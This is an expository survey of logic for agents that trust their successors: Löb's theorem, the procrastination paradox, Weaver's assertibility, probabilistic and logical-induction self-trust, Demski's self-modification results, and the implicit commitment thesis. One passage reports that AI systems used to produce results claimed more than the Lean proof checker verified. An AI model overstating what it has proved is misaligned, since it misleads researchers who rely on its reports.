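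Suppose the nth agent reasons in T(n) from Herreshoff's sequence and has enough time to check ψ(n) and complete a short proof. It can read its successor's code and see that the successor will either press the button or have a proof in T(n+1) that some later agent will. In the second case, the nth agent uses the soundness schema for T(n+1) to conclude that a later agent will press the button. The nth agent therefore concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it does not press it. Every agent reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button.

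Each agent has proved something false, which is possible because Herreshoff's systems are not 1-consistent. T(0) proves that some m codes a contradiction in ZF. An agent in T(m) would have only PA to reason with and no grounds for trusting its successor, so it would press the button. But if ZF is consistent, there is no such m, and no agent ever presses the button.

A chain of agents in PA+7, PA+6 and so on avoids the paradox. The first seven agents may each leave the button to the next, but the agent in PA has no soundness schema to rely on, so it presses the button unless it can prove some other way that a later agent will. All these systems are sound, so a proof that someone will press the button is always correct. Pakhomov and Walsh's 1-consistent systems are safe too, because "a later agent presses the button" is an existence claim, and those systems prove no false existence claims.

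The agents that reason in T_κ are protected in the same way. Suppose such an agent may leave the button alone once it has proved "if κ > 0, then a later agent presses the button". The theorems of T_κ are true when κ is 1, so a later agent does press it. The agents also cannot use the argument that misled Herreshoff's agents. From the successor's proof, the parent can infer only that a later agent presses the button if κ − 1 > 0, that is, if κ > 1, which is weaker than what the parent has to prove.

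Soundness does not help if the designers state the goal badly. Fallenstein's agents and the operating system both have to be safe for some finite number of steps or updates. This suits a goal such as never overwriting a file, because any failure happens at a particular step. An agent that puts off pressing the button forever never fails at a particular step, so it could count as safe for any number of steps. To get the button pressed, the designers would have to set a deadline or require a proof that some agent will press it.

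## Can a reasoner settle for being probably right, or entitled to assert?

The constructions in the last section kept the soundness schema and changed the systems or the goals around it. We can also weaken the schema, so that a reasoner who learns that φ is provable can infer something weaker than φ that it can still act on. Weaver replaces "φ is true" with "φ may rightly be asserted", and other researchers replace it with a probability.

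### A right to assert

For Weaver, a sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a convincing proof, whether or not any particular formal system contains it. He adds a predicate Assert to the language of arithmetic and applies it to all sentences of the new language, including those that contain Assert. Its axioms are:

- "φ and ψ" is assertible if and only if both φ and ψ are, and "φ or ψ" if and only if at least one of them is.
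- "For every n, φ(n)" is assertible if and only if φ(n) is assertible for every n.
- If φ(n) is assertible for some n, then "for some n, φ(n)" is assertible.
- If φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ.
- φ → Assert(φ), for every formula φ.

Weaver leaves out Assert(φ) → φ, the converse of the last axiom. Once we have proved that φ is assertible, we should be willing to assert φ. But accepting the general implication would mean endorsing every proof in advance, including proofs that use the implication. Weaver also doubts that every claim about assertibility has a definite truth value, because two proofs might each depend on whether the other is valid. He therefore uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume "φ or not φ", for sentences that contain Assert, and keeps the usual logic for sentences of ordinary arithmetic.

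A liar-like sentence shows why both precautions matter. Take a sentence L for which the system proves L ↔ ¬Assert(L). If L held, L would not be assertible, but the last axiom implies that it would be. So the system proves ¬L, and therefore Assert(¬L). If the system also had Assert(L) → L, it could derive ¬Assert(L) from ¬L. But ¬Assert(L) is equivalent to L, so the system would be inconsistent. Without that implication, the argument establishes ¬L but no contradiction.

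Suppose we allowed "Assert(L) or not Assert(L)". If Assert(L) holds, then both L and ¬L are assertible, and so is 0=1. Not Assert(L) is equivalent to L, which contradicts ¬L, so everything follows from it, including Assert(0=1). The system would therefore prove that 0=1 is assertible.

### A system whose theorems are all assertible

Let T be PA or an extension of PA in the same language. Let T_A be T with the axioms for Assert, induction for formulas that contain Assert, and an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. In the rest of this discussion of Weaver, □ means provability in T_A.

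T_A can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. The other axioms are assertible by the extra axiom, which is itself assertible by φ → Assert(φ). The rules of inference preserve assertibility because, if φ → ψ and φ are assertible, so is ψ. Every line of a proof is therefore assertible, by induction on the proof's length. The argument has the same form as the soundness proof for PA, with Assert in place of True, but here T_A itself proves the result.

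So T_A proves the single sentence "for every φ, if □φ, then Assert(φ)". Löb's theorem does not apply, because T_A has no general way to get from Assert(φ) back to φ. T_A also proves that its consistency is assertible. It first proves that, for each x, the sentence "x does not code a proof of 0=1" is provable, using the same two cases that Weaver used against the step from "each" to "every". All these sentences are therefore assertible, and by the second axiom, so is Con(T_A). If T_A is consistent, it still does not prove Con(T_A) itself.

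This would be of little use if false sentences were assertible too, and the axioms alone do not rule that out, because they all hold if we count every sentence as assertible. Weaver therefore proves a second theorem from outside T_A: if the axioms of T are true and φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then T_A does not prove φ, Assert(φ), Assert(Assert(φ)) or any sentence formed by applying Assert more times.

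He proves it by counting sentences as false in stages. At stage 0, the false sentences of arithmetic count as false, but no sentence of the form Assert(φ) does. At each later stage, Assert(φ) counts as false if φ did at the stage before. A conditional counts as false once its second half has been false at a stage where its first half was not. The axiom φ → Assert(φ) never counts as false, because Assert(φ) becomes false only after φ has. The missing implication, Assert(φ) → φ, fails at stage 0 when φ is 0=1.

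Weaver checks that no axiom of T_A ever counts as false and that the rules never lead to a sentence that does. If φ is a false sentence of arithmetic, then φ counts as false at stage 0, Assert(φ) at stage 1, Assert(Assert(φ)) at stage 2, and so on, so none of these sentences can be a theorem.

The theorem requires T to be sound, not just consistent. If T is S (PA plus ¬Con(PA)), then T_A proves that 0=1 is provable and therefore assertible. Yet this T_A also proves that all its theorems are assertible, so that proof is no evidence that T is sound. Designers still have to judge soundness separately.

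### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver's rule for agents is that whenever φ licenses an act, Assert(φ) licenses it too. This settles all four of the smaller trust problems:

| Problem | The agent has proved | It can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic and reflective trust | □φ | Assert(φ) |
| Reflectively coherent trust | ∀n □φ(n) | ∀n Assert(φ(n)), and so Assert(∀n φ(n)) |
| Disjunctive trust | φ ∨ □φ | Assert(φ) ∨ Assert(φ), and so Assert(φ) |

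In the Goodstein example, an agent whose T is PA can now install the program. It still can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but it can prove that this is assertible. The rule also avoids the problem with deleting provability formulas wherever they occur. An agent can't use the rule to remove them from the two halves of a conditional, because no axiom moves a conditional inside Assert.

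Successors that act are harder to approve. From the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor does b, it has a proof that doing b achieves the goal G. So if the successor does b, both "doing b achieves G" and "the successor does b" are assertible, and therefore so is G. The parent has proved that building the successor makes G assertible, but the successor's standard was that its act achieves G. If the parent accepts Assert(G), the parent's own parent has to accept Assert(Assert(G)), and each earlier generation needs one more Assert.

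A first agent that accepts five Asserts can therefore have only five generations of successors, like an agent in T+5. Weaver avoids this by leaving the number unspecified, as Fallenstein did with κ. He adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … and axioms that make each constant one greater than the next, so κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. The first agent may do b only if it has proved "b achieves G" with κ₁ Asserts in front, the second needs κ₂ Asserts, and so on. All the agents reason in the same system, and the first can approve the second because the argument above adds one Assert to κ₂, which makes κ₁.

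Any finite number of these equations can hold of ordinary numbers, so they don't introduce a contradiction, but they can't all hold at once because the κs would form an endless descending sequence. Fallenstein's κ, by contrast, could be any ordinary number. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

It is unclear what κ₁ Asserts guarantee. Weaver's theorem about false sentences covers any ordinary number of Asserts, but he only assumes that a version of it holds for the enlarged system. The procrastination paradox also seems to return, because each agent may leave pressing the button to the next one.

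### A sentence about its own probability

A reasoner could also give up certainty. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano and colleagues studied how much a reasoner can know about its own probabilities. Their reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol P for those probabilities.

A reasoner cannot know all its own probabilities exactly. Let R be a sentence for which the reasoner is certain that R ↔ P(R) < 0.3, where P(R) is the probability it gives R. If P(R) is below 0.3 and the reasoner knows this, it is certain that R is true, so P(R) must be 1. If P(R) is 0.3 or more and the reasoner knows this, it is certain that R is false, so P(R) must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the reasoner cannot know P(R) exactly.

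Christiano and colleagues ask for slightly less. If the reasoner gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, it must be certain that a < P(φ) < b. This still rules out every probability for R except 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that P(R) is between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.299 and 0.301, and so on, but it gives P(R) < 0.3 a probability of only 0.3, because that sentence is equivalent to R.

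They proved that for any consistent theory, there are probabilities that obey the usual laws, equal 1 for the theory's axioms and meet this requirement for every sentence. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and doesn't show how to compute the probabilities.

The reasoner still has strange beliefs about itself. It gives probability 0.3 to P(R) < 0.3, but probability 0 to P(R) < 0.29, to P(R) < 0.299 and so on. Any ordinary number below 0.3 is also below one of these values, so the reasoner is giving 30% probability to P(R) having a non-standard value, infinitesimally less than 0.3. It is certain that "P(R) < 0.3 − 1/n" fails for each particular n, but gives 30% to the claim that it holds for some n. The system S has the same defect in an extreme form, in what it proves about contradictions in PA.

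If we replace 30% with 100%, the reasoner becomes certain of something false. Let Q be a sentence equivalent to P(Q) < 1. If the reasoner gave Q a probability below 1, it would be certain that P(Q) < 1, and therefore certain of Q. So it must give Q probability 1, which makes it certain that P(Q) < 1, and that is false.

Such a reasoner can't endorse its own requirement as a general principle. Suppose it is certain that P obeys the laws of probability. If the requirement held for P in general, P(Q) < 1 would imply that P gives the sentence "P(Q) < 1" probability 1. That sentence is equivalent to Q, so P(Q) would also be 1, which contradicts P(Q) < 1. The reasoner is certain that P(Q) < 1, so it is certain that the general principle is false, even though its own probabilities satisfy every case of it.

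### Trusting a later self

A reasoner can know what it believes without trusting those beliefs. A closer counterpart of the soundness schema would let a reasoner find φ probable now after learning only that it will find φ probable later. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind in *Logical Induction* (2016).

A logical inductor is an algorithm that sets prices between 0 and 1 for sentences of arithmetic each day, while a slow process lists more theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) compares each sentence to a stock. By definition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a bounded amount can make unlimited profits at these prices.

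Write P_n(φ) for the price of φ on day n, E_n for expected values according to that day's prices, and f(n) for some later day. The self-trust theorem is:

E_n(1(φ_n) × H_n) ≳ p × E_n(H_n)

Here φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... is a sequence of sentences that a program can write out quickly, and 1(φ_n) is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise. H_n is 0 if the later price, P_f(n)(φ_n), is at most p and 1 if that price is at least p + δ, for some small δ, and it rises linearly in between. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right tends to 0 as n grows.

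For example, let φ_n be "the digit of π in position 10ⁿ is 7", and let f(n) be a day by which the inductor has calculated that digit. On day n it can't do the calculation, so it gives φ_n a price of about 0.1, and it gives about the same probability to a later price close to 1. If p is 0.9, E_n(H_n) is about 0.1, so the left side has to be about 0.09 or more. At least about nine tenths of the probability of a high later price therefore belongs to cases in which the digit is 7. If the inductor learned on day n only that its later price would be high, it would already be confident that the digit is 7.

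H_n rises gradually because of sentences like R. Suppose φ_n is equivalent to "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is below 0.3". If the later price is above 0.3, φ_n is false, so with a sharp cut-off at 0.3, a high later price would be evidence against φ_n. But the later price ends up extremely close to 0.3. H_n is then close to 0 whether the price is above or below 0.3, so both sides of the formula are close to 0 and the theorem holds.

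The theorem covers only the long run. It allows any finite number of failures, however bad, and we can't use it to determine whether a given day is late enough to rely on the inductor's beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is also far too slow to use.

Logical induction doesn't restore certainty about consistency either. For any computable f, the probability a logical inductor assigns to "PA has no proof of 0=1 of length at most f(n)" tends to 1 as n grows. But if PA is sound, the probability it assigns to Con(PA) tends to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

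The theorem is also only about beliefs. It doesn't show that an agent would be content to let its later self choose what to do.

### An agent that gains nothing by changing itself

Demski and colleagues study that question in *Understanding Trust* for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting one of its later decisions if, given the chance, it wouldn't prefer to change that decision.

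Many agents fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a disposition to pay is worth $45 on average. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that reasons from what it now knows refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself to pay. Wei Dai proposed updateless agents, which judge each act as a commitment they could have made in advance, using their original probabilities. An updateless agent pays without modifying itself.

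In one version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses its responses to all situations at once, which makes trust easy to prove. Any plan that includes self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same outward behaviour without it. If rewards depend only on behaviour, the counterpart is just as good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later one to trust. The agent also has to settle every later act in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid.

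Dai's original version chooses one response at a time, so its responses may be poorly coordinated. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button twice, knows which press is which, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If it assigns an 80% probability to pressing red the other time, red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. Yet it would rather rewire itself to press green both times. A theorem about this kind of agent therefore has to assume that its separate choices are well coordinated.

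With such an assumption and four others, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to its best alternative. One of the assumptions is that a modification can fix only a single response in another situation. Suppose the agent can act now in a way that forces it to do c later. The proof compares this with acting now and leaving the later choice open:

| Line | Expected utility | Assumption |
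|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forcing c is worth the same as pretending to force it and then doing c anyway | Only behaviour matters |
| 2 | That is worth at most as much as the best pair of acts, one now and one later | None |
| 3 | That is worth at most as much as the best act now, given that the later act will be "whichever belongs to the best pair" | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| 4 | That is worth the same as the best act now, given that the later act will be "whichever looks best when the time comes" | The choices are coordinated |
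| 5 | That is worth the same as the best act now, with nothing said about the later act | The agent knows how it makes decisions |

The argument depends mostly on line 3. Suppose the agent estimates that going left later is worth 10 and going right is worth 6, but it hasn't finished comparing the two estimates and gives a 75% probability that left will come out better. If it knows only that it will later take whichever act is better, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. It would therefore rather force itself to go left, which is worth 10. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 10 from "whichever is better", even if it doesn't know which that is. An agent that knew the result of every calculation would meet this requirement automatically, but it would also know what it was going to do.

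Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They say it almost violates the Vingean principle. It plays much the same role as line 4 in the argument for building a successor, where the parent needed the soundness schema. No counterpart of Löb's theorem shows that the assumption is impossible, so the obstacle is less severe. But by relying on this assumption, the theorem takes for granted most of the self-trust that we wanted to explain. The assumption also involves the agent's expectations about its own expectations, so the limits that Christiano and colleagues found apply to it. Demski and colleagues suggest logical induction as a more realistic basis but don't prove a theorem of this kind for it.

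*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript with no named author, tries to weaken the assumption. If the agent may underestimate its later choice by up to ε, the same proof shows that it never prefers a modification by more than ε. The manuscript then argues that for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, the average preference for modification tends to 0. This argument needs either further assumptions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related, or a commitment to keep trying every combination of acts, which is dangerous if some acts are irreversible. Even if the average tends to 0, the agent may still prefer to modify itself on rare occasions, and one permanent modification could do harm.

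In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski describes his 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* as an incremental improvement on the first paper, which treated self-modifications as special acts that always work. The 2025 paper allows any act some chance of disrupting the agent's later computation.

More recently, Abram Demski has given decision theory a lower priority, according to his page at MATS, a research training programme where he is a mentor. He now asks when one logical inductor, representing human science and philosophy, should trust another, representing progress in AI.

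His work on this with Anson Berns starts from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues about deferring to experts. In the paper's strongest sense of trust, you trust an expert if, for any quantity, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t would always make your own estimate at least t. This resembles the self-trust theorem, but applies to any quantity and any expert.

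Trust of this kind covers choices as well as beliefs. Suppose the expert must choose between acts a and b, and let X be the utility of a minus the utility of b. The expert chooses a only if its estimate of X is at least 0. If you learned that its estimate was at least 0, your own estimate would be too, so you would expect a to be no worse than b. The same reasoning applies with a and b exchanged. You therefore expect the expert's choice to be at least as good as either act, without knowing what it will choose.

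The argument assumes that handing over the decision doesn't change what the acts are worth. In *What comes with cheap math?*, Demski lists related limitations of his work with Berns, which ignores updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions. He and Berns produced most of the results with AI systems and verified them with the proof checker Lean. At the time of writing, Demski had not read the Lean versions, and several large gaps had already appeared between what the AI systems claimed and what Lean had checked.

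## May a reasoner accept a soundness schema that it cannot prove?

Few people who use PA doubt that it is consistent, although PA does not prove Con(PA). If they are right to be confident, there must be some way to accept a statement of soundness without proving it in the system they already use. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a system is thereby committed to its soundness.

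Halbach traces the thesis to a 1939 paper by Alan Turing on repeatedly extending a system to make it more complete. Feferman developed Turing's idea in his 1962 paper, and in 1991 he wrote that the process produces systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

In *Reflecting on believability*, Głowacki and Łełyk (2024) distinguish two senses of being "committed" to the soundness statements, as either being obliged to accept them, which is the philosopher Walter Dean's version, or merely being entitled to, which is Leon Horsten's. For Halbach, people accept a system if they use it and are willing to call its theorems true without qualification. Mathematicians don't accept the axioms for groups in this sense, because those axioms describe many different structures.

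The thesis also can't cover every system. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, already decides every sentence in its language, so accepting it leaves nothing further to be committed to. The system S (PA plus ¬Con(PA)) refutes its own consistency, so under the thesis anyone who accepted S would be committed to a contradiction. Dean excludes S by requiring ω-consistency, which means that a system must not prove that some number lacks a property while also proving, of each of 0, 1, 2, ..., that it has the property. Halbach objects that people must be able to tell whether their system meets this condition, and they can't simply check ω-consistency.

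### From certain axioms to a certain schema

The most familiar argument for the thesis uses truth. If we accept PA, we think its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so we should think its theorems are true. This is the soundness proof in CT(PA). Brauer (2022) points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that someone who argues this way relies explicitly on PA plus a theory of truth. The argument therefore doesn't show what accepting PA alone involves.

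Brauer tries to do without truth. He calls a sentence mathematically certain for a person who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. A philosophical worry about whether numbers exist doesn't count as a mathematical ground, but the known error rate of a probabilistic test for primes does. Let A be a system's axioms, under a description that the person understands and agrees with. Brauer's argument has two premises:

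- It is certain that if A holds and A proves φ, then φ.
- If an implication is certain and its first half is certain, then its second half is certain.

We can rearrange the first premise as "if A holds, then if A proves φ, then φ". If A is certain, the second premise makes the soundness schema for φ, "if A proves φ, then φ", certain too. Brauer's example is Robinson's Q, whose few simple axioms seem to him beyond mathematical doubt.

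The difficulty is that the first premise is equivalent to the schema itself for a reasoner who already has the axioms in A, so a consistent system can't prove it for every φ. Brauer takes the premise to be obvious, and his argument requires only that nobody has grounds for doubting it. But having no grounds for doubt is weaker support than a proof. The designers of early HOL presumably saw no reason to doubt their rule for definitions, which turned out to allow a contradiction.

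Brauer concludes that, if his view is right, we can never be certain that a particular computable list of axioms proves all and only the mathematically certain sentences. If we were certain of this, we would also be certain that the list is consistent. But by Gödel's second theorem, the list would not prove its own consistency, so it would miss a sentence that is certain.

The argument doesn't extend easily to systems we have good but imperfect reasons to believe. A referee pointed out to Brauer that if justification passed from axioms to theorems in the same way, nobody could be justified in believing an inconsistent system, because they would also be justified in believing 0=1. This requirement is too demanding, since people can have good reasons for beliefs that turn out to conflict.

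Brauer also defends only the soundness schema and stays neutral about the uniform one. To get from claims about individual numbers to "for all x", a person would apparently have to know that every number has a numeral, which would rule out nonstandard models. So even if his argument succeeds, it doesn't give a parent the uniform schema, which the parent needs to approve a successor because it has to reason about every act the successor might choose.

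### Two principles that yield the uniform schema

Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai reach the uniform schema by asking what any reasonable notion of commitment must satisfy. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* restates two principles that they introduced in 2022:

- Invariance: if weak arithmetic proves that a fast program turns every proof in U into a proof of the same sentence in T, then accepting T brings all the commitments that accepting U does.
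- Reflection: if weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2), ... are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system brings a commitment to ∀x φ(x).

To derive the uniform schema for a formula φ(x), let U be T plus, for each pair of numbers p and n, the axiom "if p is a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)".

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| T already proves all of U's extra axioms, and a fast program can write out the proofs | Each extra axiom concerns one given text, which T can check |
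| Accepting T brings all the commitments that accepting U does | Invariance |
| Accepting U brings a commitment to "for all p and n, if p is a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)" | Reflection |
| Accepting T brings a commitment to the uniform schema for φ | The two previous steps |

Someone who accepts PA is therefore committed to Goodstein's theorem, which PA+1 proves. The two principles don't force any commitment beyond T+1, because both are satisfied if we count exactly the theorems of T+1 as the commitments of T.

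Neither principle adds much strength on its own. Invariance holds if a system's only commitments are its own theorems. Reflection adds no new theorems to a system like PA, whose axioms come from finitely many schemas. The extra strength comes from applying Reflection to U, whose axioms nobody would normally choose.

A sceptic can resist this. PA's induction axioms are instances of a single idea, so someone who accepts each of them can naturally accept the generalisation. U's extra axioms hold for different reasons, some because T proves φ(n) and others because p isn't a proof of it. Someone who finds no common pattern in them may accept Reflection for PA's usual axioms but deny that changing the list of axioms preserves all commitments. This is the same step from "each" to "all" that a system can't justify for itself, so the principles are unlikely to convince someone who already doubts that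 step.

Łełyk and Nicolai then apply their principles repeatedly. If accepting T commits us to T+1, and we can recognise this, we seem to be committed to T+2 as well, and so on through the limit stages. They derive the schemas for every stage below ω² (the limit of ω, ω·2, ω·3, ...) and conjecture that the method reaches at least ω^ω.

Set theory is harder to handle, because Reflection needs a name for everything that x can stand for. If the language has names only for the natural numbers, the argument still gives Con(ZFC) and the uniform schema for statements about natural numbers. If we add a name for every set, Reflection gives nothing new. The new names don't appear in ZFC's axioms, so a proof that uses one of them would work for any other set, and already proves the general statement.

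### Entitlement and believability

In a 2021 paper that Halbach discusses, Horsten calls the soundness schema a presupposition of the project of working in a system. Horsten doesn't try to derive the schema from anything, but argues that people may believe such a presupposition without a soundness proof. Brauer explains the general idea that if an inquiry makes sense only on some assumption, a person engaged in the inquiry has a default right, or entitlement, to that assumption. This approach applies to more systems than Brauer's own argument does, because the system doesn't have to be certain. But entitlement is usually thought to be weaker than justification, and it is more controversial.

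A related argument is that relying on an inconsistent system would be pointless, since it would prove everything. Brauer replies that this gives us a practical reason to proceed as if the system were consistent, rather than evidence that it is. The practical reason isn't conclusive either, because people might use an inconsistent system for centuries without harm if its shortest contradiction were too long for anyone to write down.

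Halbach finds Horsten's claim too bold, since a person who accepted S could not reasonably believe that S is consistent. He also says he wouldn't let a student use Horsten's argument in a logic exam in place of a soundness proof by induction. Horsten could answer the first objection that an entitlement lapses when the system refutes the assumption. This answer wouldn't work for systems whose faults are harder to detect.

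Cezary Cieśliński's approach uses a formal theory of which sentences are believable. He uses it partly to defend deflationism, the view that the equivalences True(φ) ↔ φ are all there is to know about truth. For each φ separately, the equivalences prove that ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, but they are too weak to prove general facts like this for all φ at once. Adding the uniform schema for the theory of these equivalences makes the general facts provable. So if accepting the equivalences commits deflationists to the schema, they can prove the general facts as well.

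Głowacki and Łełyk argue that their formal results favour Cieśliński's theory of believability over its main competitors. But they also find that the theory doesn't support his claim that truth is "epistemically light", because a generalised form of a well-known objection to deflationism applies to it. The original objection is that a notion with no substance of its own shouldn't let us prove new facts about other things. A reasoner who uses believability to reach the soundness schema still has to say why the principles of believability are acceptable.

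### Where might a reasoner stop?

Dean argues that some people can reasonably accept a system without accepting anything stronger. He calls a system epistemically stable if some view of mathematics justifies it but nothing stronger. If such systems exist, accepting one doesn't always commit a person to its soundness schema. Brauer discusses Dean's two examples.

The first is finitism, as William Tait described it in 1981. Tait's finitists understand numbers as finite sequences and accept any particular function that can be built by repeating steps they already understand. Tait argues that they can accept exactly the theorems of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a system weaker than PA. But they have no general notion of a function, so they can't understand a description of PRA as a whole and can only accept its axioms as they come up.

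Brauer replies that his thesis applies only to people who can recognise a description of the system as a description of what they accept. Finitists have no such description, so they aren't a counterexample. The reply seems right, but it means that accepting every axiom of a system is not enough to commit anyone to its soundness. A program could likewise accept every axiom of T when given it, yet be unable to recognise T as the system it uses.

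Dean's second example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA proves every purely arithmetical truth, meaning every truth we can recognize just by understanding the natural numbers. To see that Gödel's sentence for PA is true, we also have to understand what provability in PA is and see that PA is consistent. Isaacson therefore does not count the sentence as purely arithmetical.

Brauer concedes part of this, because a very intelligent animal might understand numbers well enough to accept PA's axioms without having any concept of proof. Such an animal would not be in a position to accept the schema. He therefore restricts the thesis to creatures that have the concept of proof. Isaacson can accept the restricted thesis, since his claim is about the grounds on which people accept Con(PA), and people usually have concepts beyond those of arithmetic. The exception does not apply to the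 agents in the earlier sections, because they reason about proofs.

Dean also points to the strength of the commitment. The uniform schema for PA is equivalent to induction up to ε₀ for all formulas, and he doubts that a person commits to this just by accepting PA. Brauer doesn't find it implausible, and thinks the disagreement comes down to conflicting intuitions.

### A reasonable theory that reflection makes inconsistent

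Halbach objects that repeatedly accepting soundness schemas can lead from a reasonable system to a contradiction. His main example is a theory of truth that proves only true sentences of arithmetic until a further step of acceptance makes it inconsistent. S isn't a good example, since nobody has a reason to adopt it.

Let R(0) be PA with a truth predicate, True, induction for all formulas that contain it, and the usual truth axioms for "not", "and" and "for all". Unlike CT(PA), it applies these axioms to sentences that contain True, and it has no axiom about which equations are true. Its purpose is to prove that logic is sound. For example, it proves that every sentence of the form "φ or not φ" is true, including those that contain True. R(0) proves the same sentences of arithmetic as PA.

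Let R(1) be R(0) plus the axiom "every sentence that R(0) proves is true", let R(2) be R(1) plus the same axiom for R(1), and so on. R(ω) is the union of all these systems.

We can show that each R(n) proves only true sentences of arithmetic by interpreting True in rounds. In the first round, True applies to nothing. In each later round, it applies to exactly the sentences that were true in the round before. The axioms of R(0) hold from the second round on, because "not", "and" and "for all" behaved normally in the previous round. Everything that R(0) proves is therefore true from the second round on, so the axioms of R(1) hold from the third round on. In the same way, the axioms of R(n) hold from round n + 2 on. Sentences of arithmetic don't mention True, so they have the same truth value in every round, and no R(n) proves a false one. Neither does R(ω), since each of its proofs belongs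 to some R(n).

The trouble comes from a sentence that Vann McGee's work in 1985 made well known. Write M₀ for a sentence M, M₁ for True(M), M₂ for True(True(M)), and so on. The diagonal construction gives an M that is equivalent to "for some k, M_k is not true". R(1) proves M as follows:

| Line | R(1) proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If M fails, every M_k is true | What M is equivalent to |
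| 2 | If M fails, M is true | Line 1, with k = 0 |
| 3 | If M fails, then for every k, the sentence "M_k is true" is true | Line 1, since this sentence is M_(k+1) |
| 4 | If M fails, the sentence "every M_k is true" is true | Line 3 and the truth axiom for "for all" |
| 5 | If M fails, ¬M is true | Line 4, since R(0) proves that ¬M is equivalent to that sentence |
| 6 | M | Lines 2 and 5, since M and ¬M can't both be true |

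Since R(1) proves M, R(2) proves True(M), R(3) proves True(True(M)), and so on, R(ω) proves each of the sentences "M₀ is true", "M₁ is true", "M₂ is true", and so on. But it also proves M, so it proves that one of them is false. As with S, this isn't a contradiction, but it makes R(ω) ω-inconsistent, and however late the round, some theorem of R(ω) fails to hold there.

R(ω+1) adds the axiom that every sentence provable in R(ω) is true. PA can prove that R(ω) proves M_k for every k, so R(ω+1) proves that every M_k is true. This contradicts M, so R(ω+1) is inconsistent. Adding the uniform schema for R(ω) has the same effect.

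Someone who accepts both R(0) and the thesis is therefore committed to a contradiction after ω+1 steps. Halbach concludes that if the thesis is correct, then before we accept a system we have to ask whether it is consistent and also whether everything we can reach from it by repeated reflection is consistent.

### Does the example count against the thesis for PA?

The same thing can't happen to PA, because its axioms are true and so are those of every T+α that starts from it. The problem in R(ω+1) comes from applying the soundness statement to sentences that contain True. The instances of the uniform schema for R(ω) that concern only arithmetic are all true. Adding them to R(ω) is safe, because any proof in the combined system uses only finitely many axioms of R(ω), and all of those hold in some round, where the arithmetical instances hold too.

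Accepting only a consistency statement is also safe here, because Con(R(ω)) is a true sentence of arithmetic and so adds no contradiction. Maciej Głowacki and Matteo Zicchetti use consistency as their example when they state the thesis in a 2026 paper on epistemic stability. Commitment to consistency alone is easier to defend but gives a reasoner much less, because a consistent system can still prove false existence claims.

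Halbach gives a second theory to answer defenders of the full thesis who might blame R(0) for letting True apply to sentences that contain True. This theory has infinitely many truth predicates, True₀, True₁, True₂, and so on. Each applies only to sentences whose truth predicates have higher numbers, so none applies to sentences that contain it. The theory proves no false sentences of arithmetic, but adding its uniform schema makes it inconsistent.

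This second theory also shows that truth axioms don't always yield a soundness proof. True₀ satisfies the usual axioms for the part of the theory that doesn't mention it, but the theory doesn't prove that everything provable in that part is true. A single argument shows that all of PA's induction axioms are true, but no such argument covers all the axioms for this theory's infinitely many predicates, because those axioms don't come from finitely many schemas.

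Halbach admits that a critic could call both theories unreasonable, but the critic would then have to explain what makes a system unreasonable. He would also like to find natural systems that become inconsistent only after many repetitions of the ordinary schemas, but has no good examples yet. He suspects that "implicit commitment is a delusion". In his view, people who accept PA quickly accept a theory of truth for it, or a structure that it describes, and put together an informal soundness proof, then forget that they added anything. They are less confident about less familiar systems, where it isn't clear what to add.

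His explanation fits the evidence better than the general form of the thesis does, because it accounts for both our confidence in PA's soundness and our hesitation about R(ω). On his explanation, that confidence can still be justified, since we may have good reasons to accept the truth axioms, but it doesn't follow from accepting PA alone.

### Every arithmetical truth, for those who know the way

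Turing conjectured that every true sentence of arithmetic would follow from PA if we accepted the local schema enough times. *Feferman's completeness theorem* explains that Feferman proved this for the uniform schema in 1962. For every true sentence of arithmetic, some ordinal α can be coded so that the sentence follows from PA after α repetitions of the uniform schema. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, α can always be below ω^(ω^ω + 1), which is far below ε₀.

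This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the choice of coding depends on the sentence being proved, and no single coding works for every sentence. If one did, a computer could list the axioms of a consistent system that proves every true sentence of arithmetic, which the theorem rules out.

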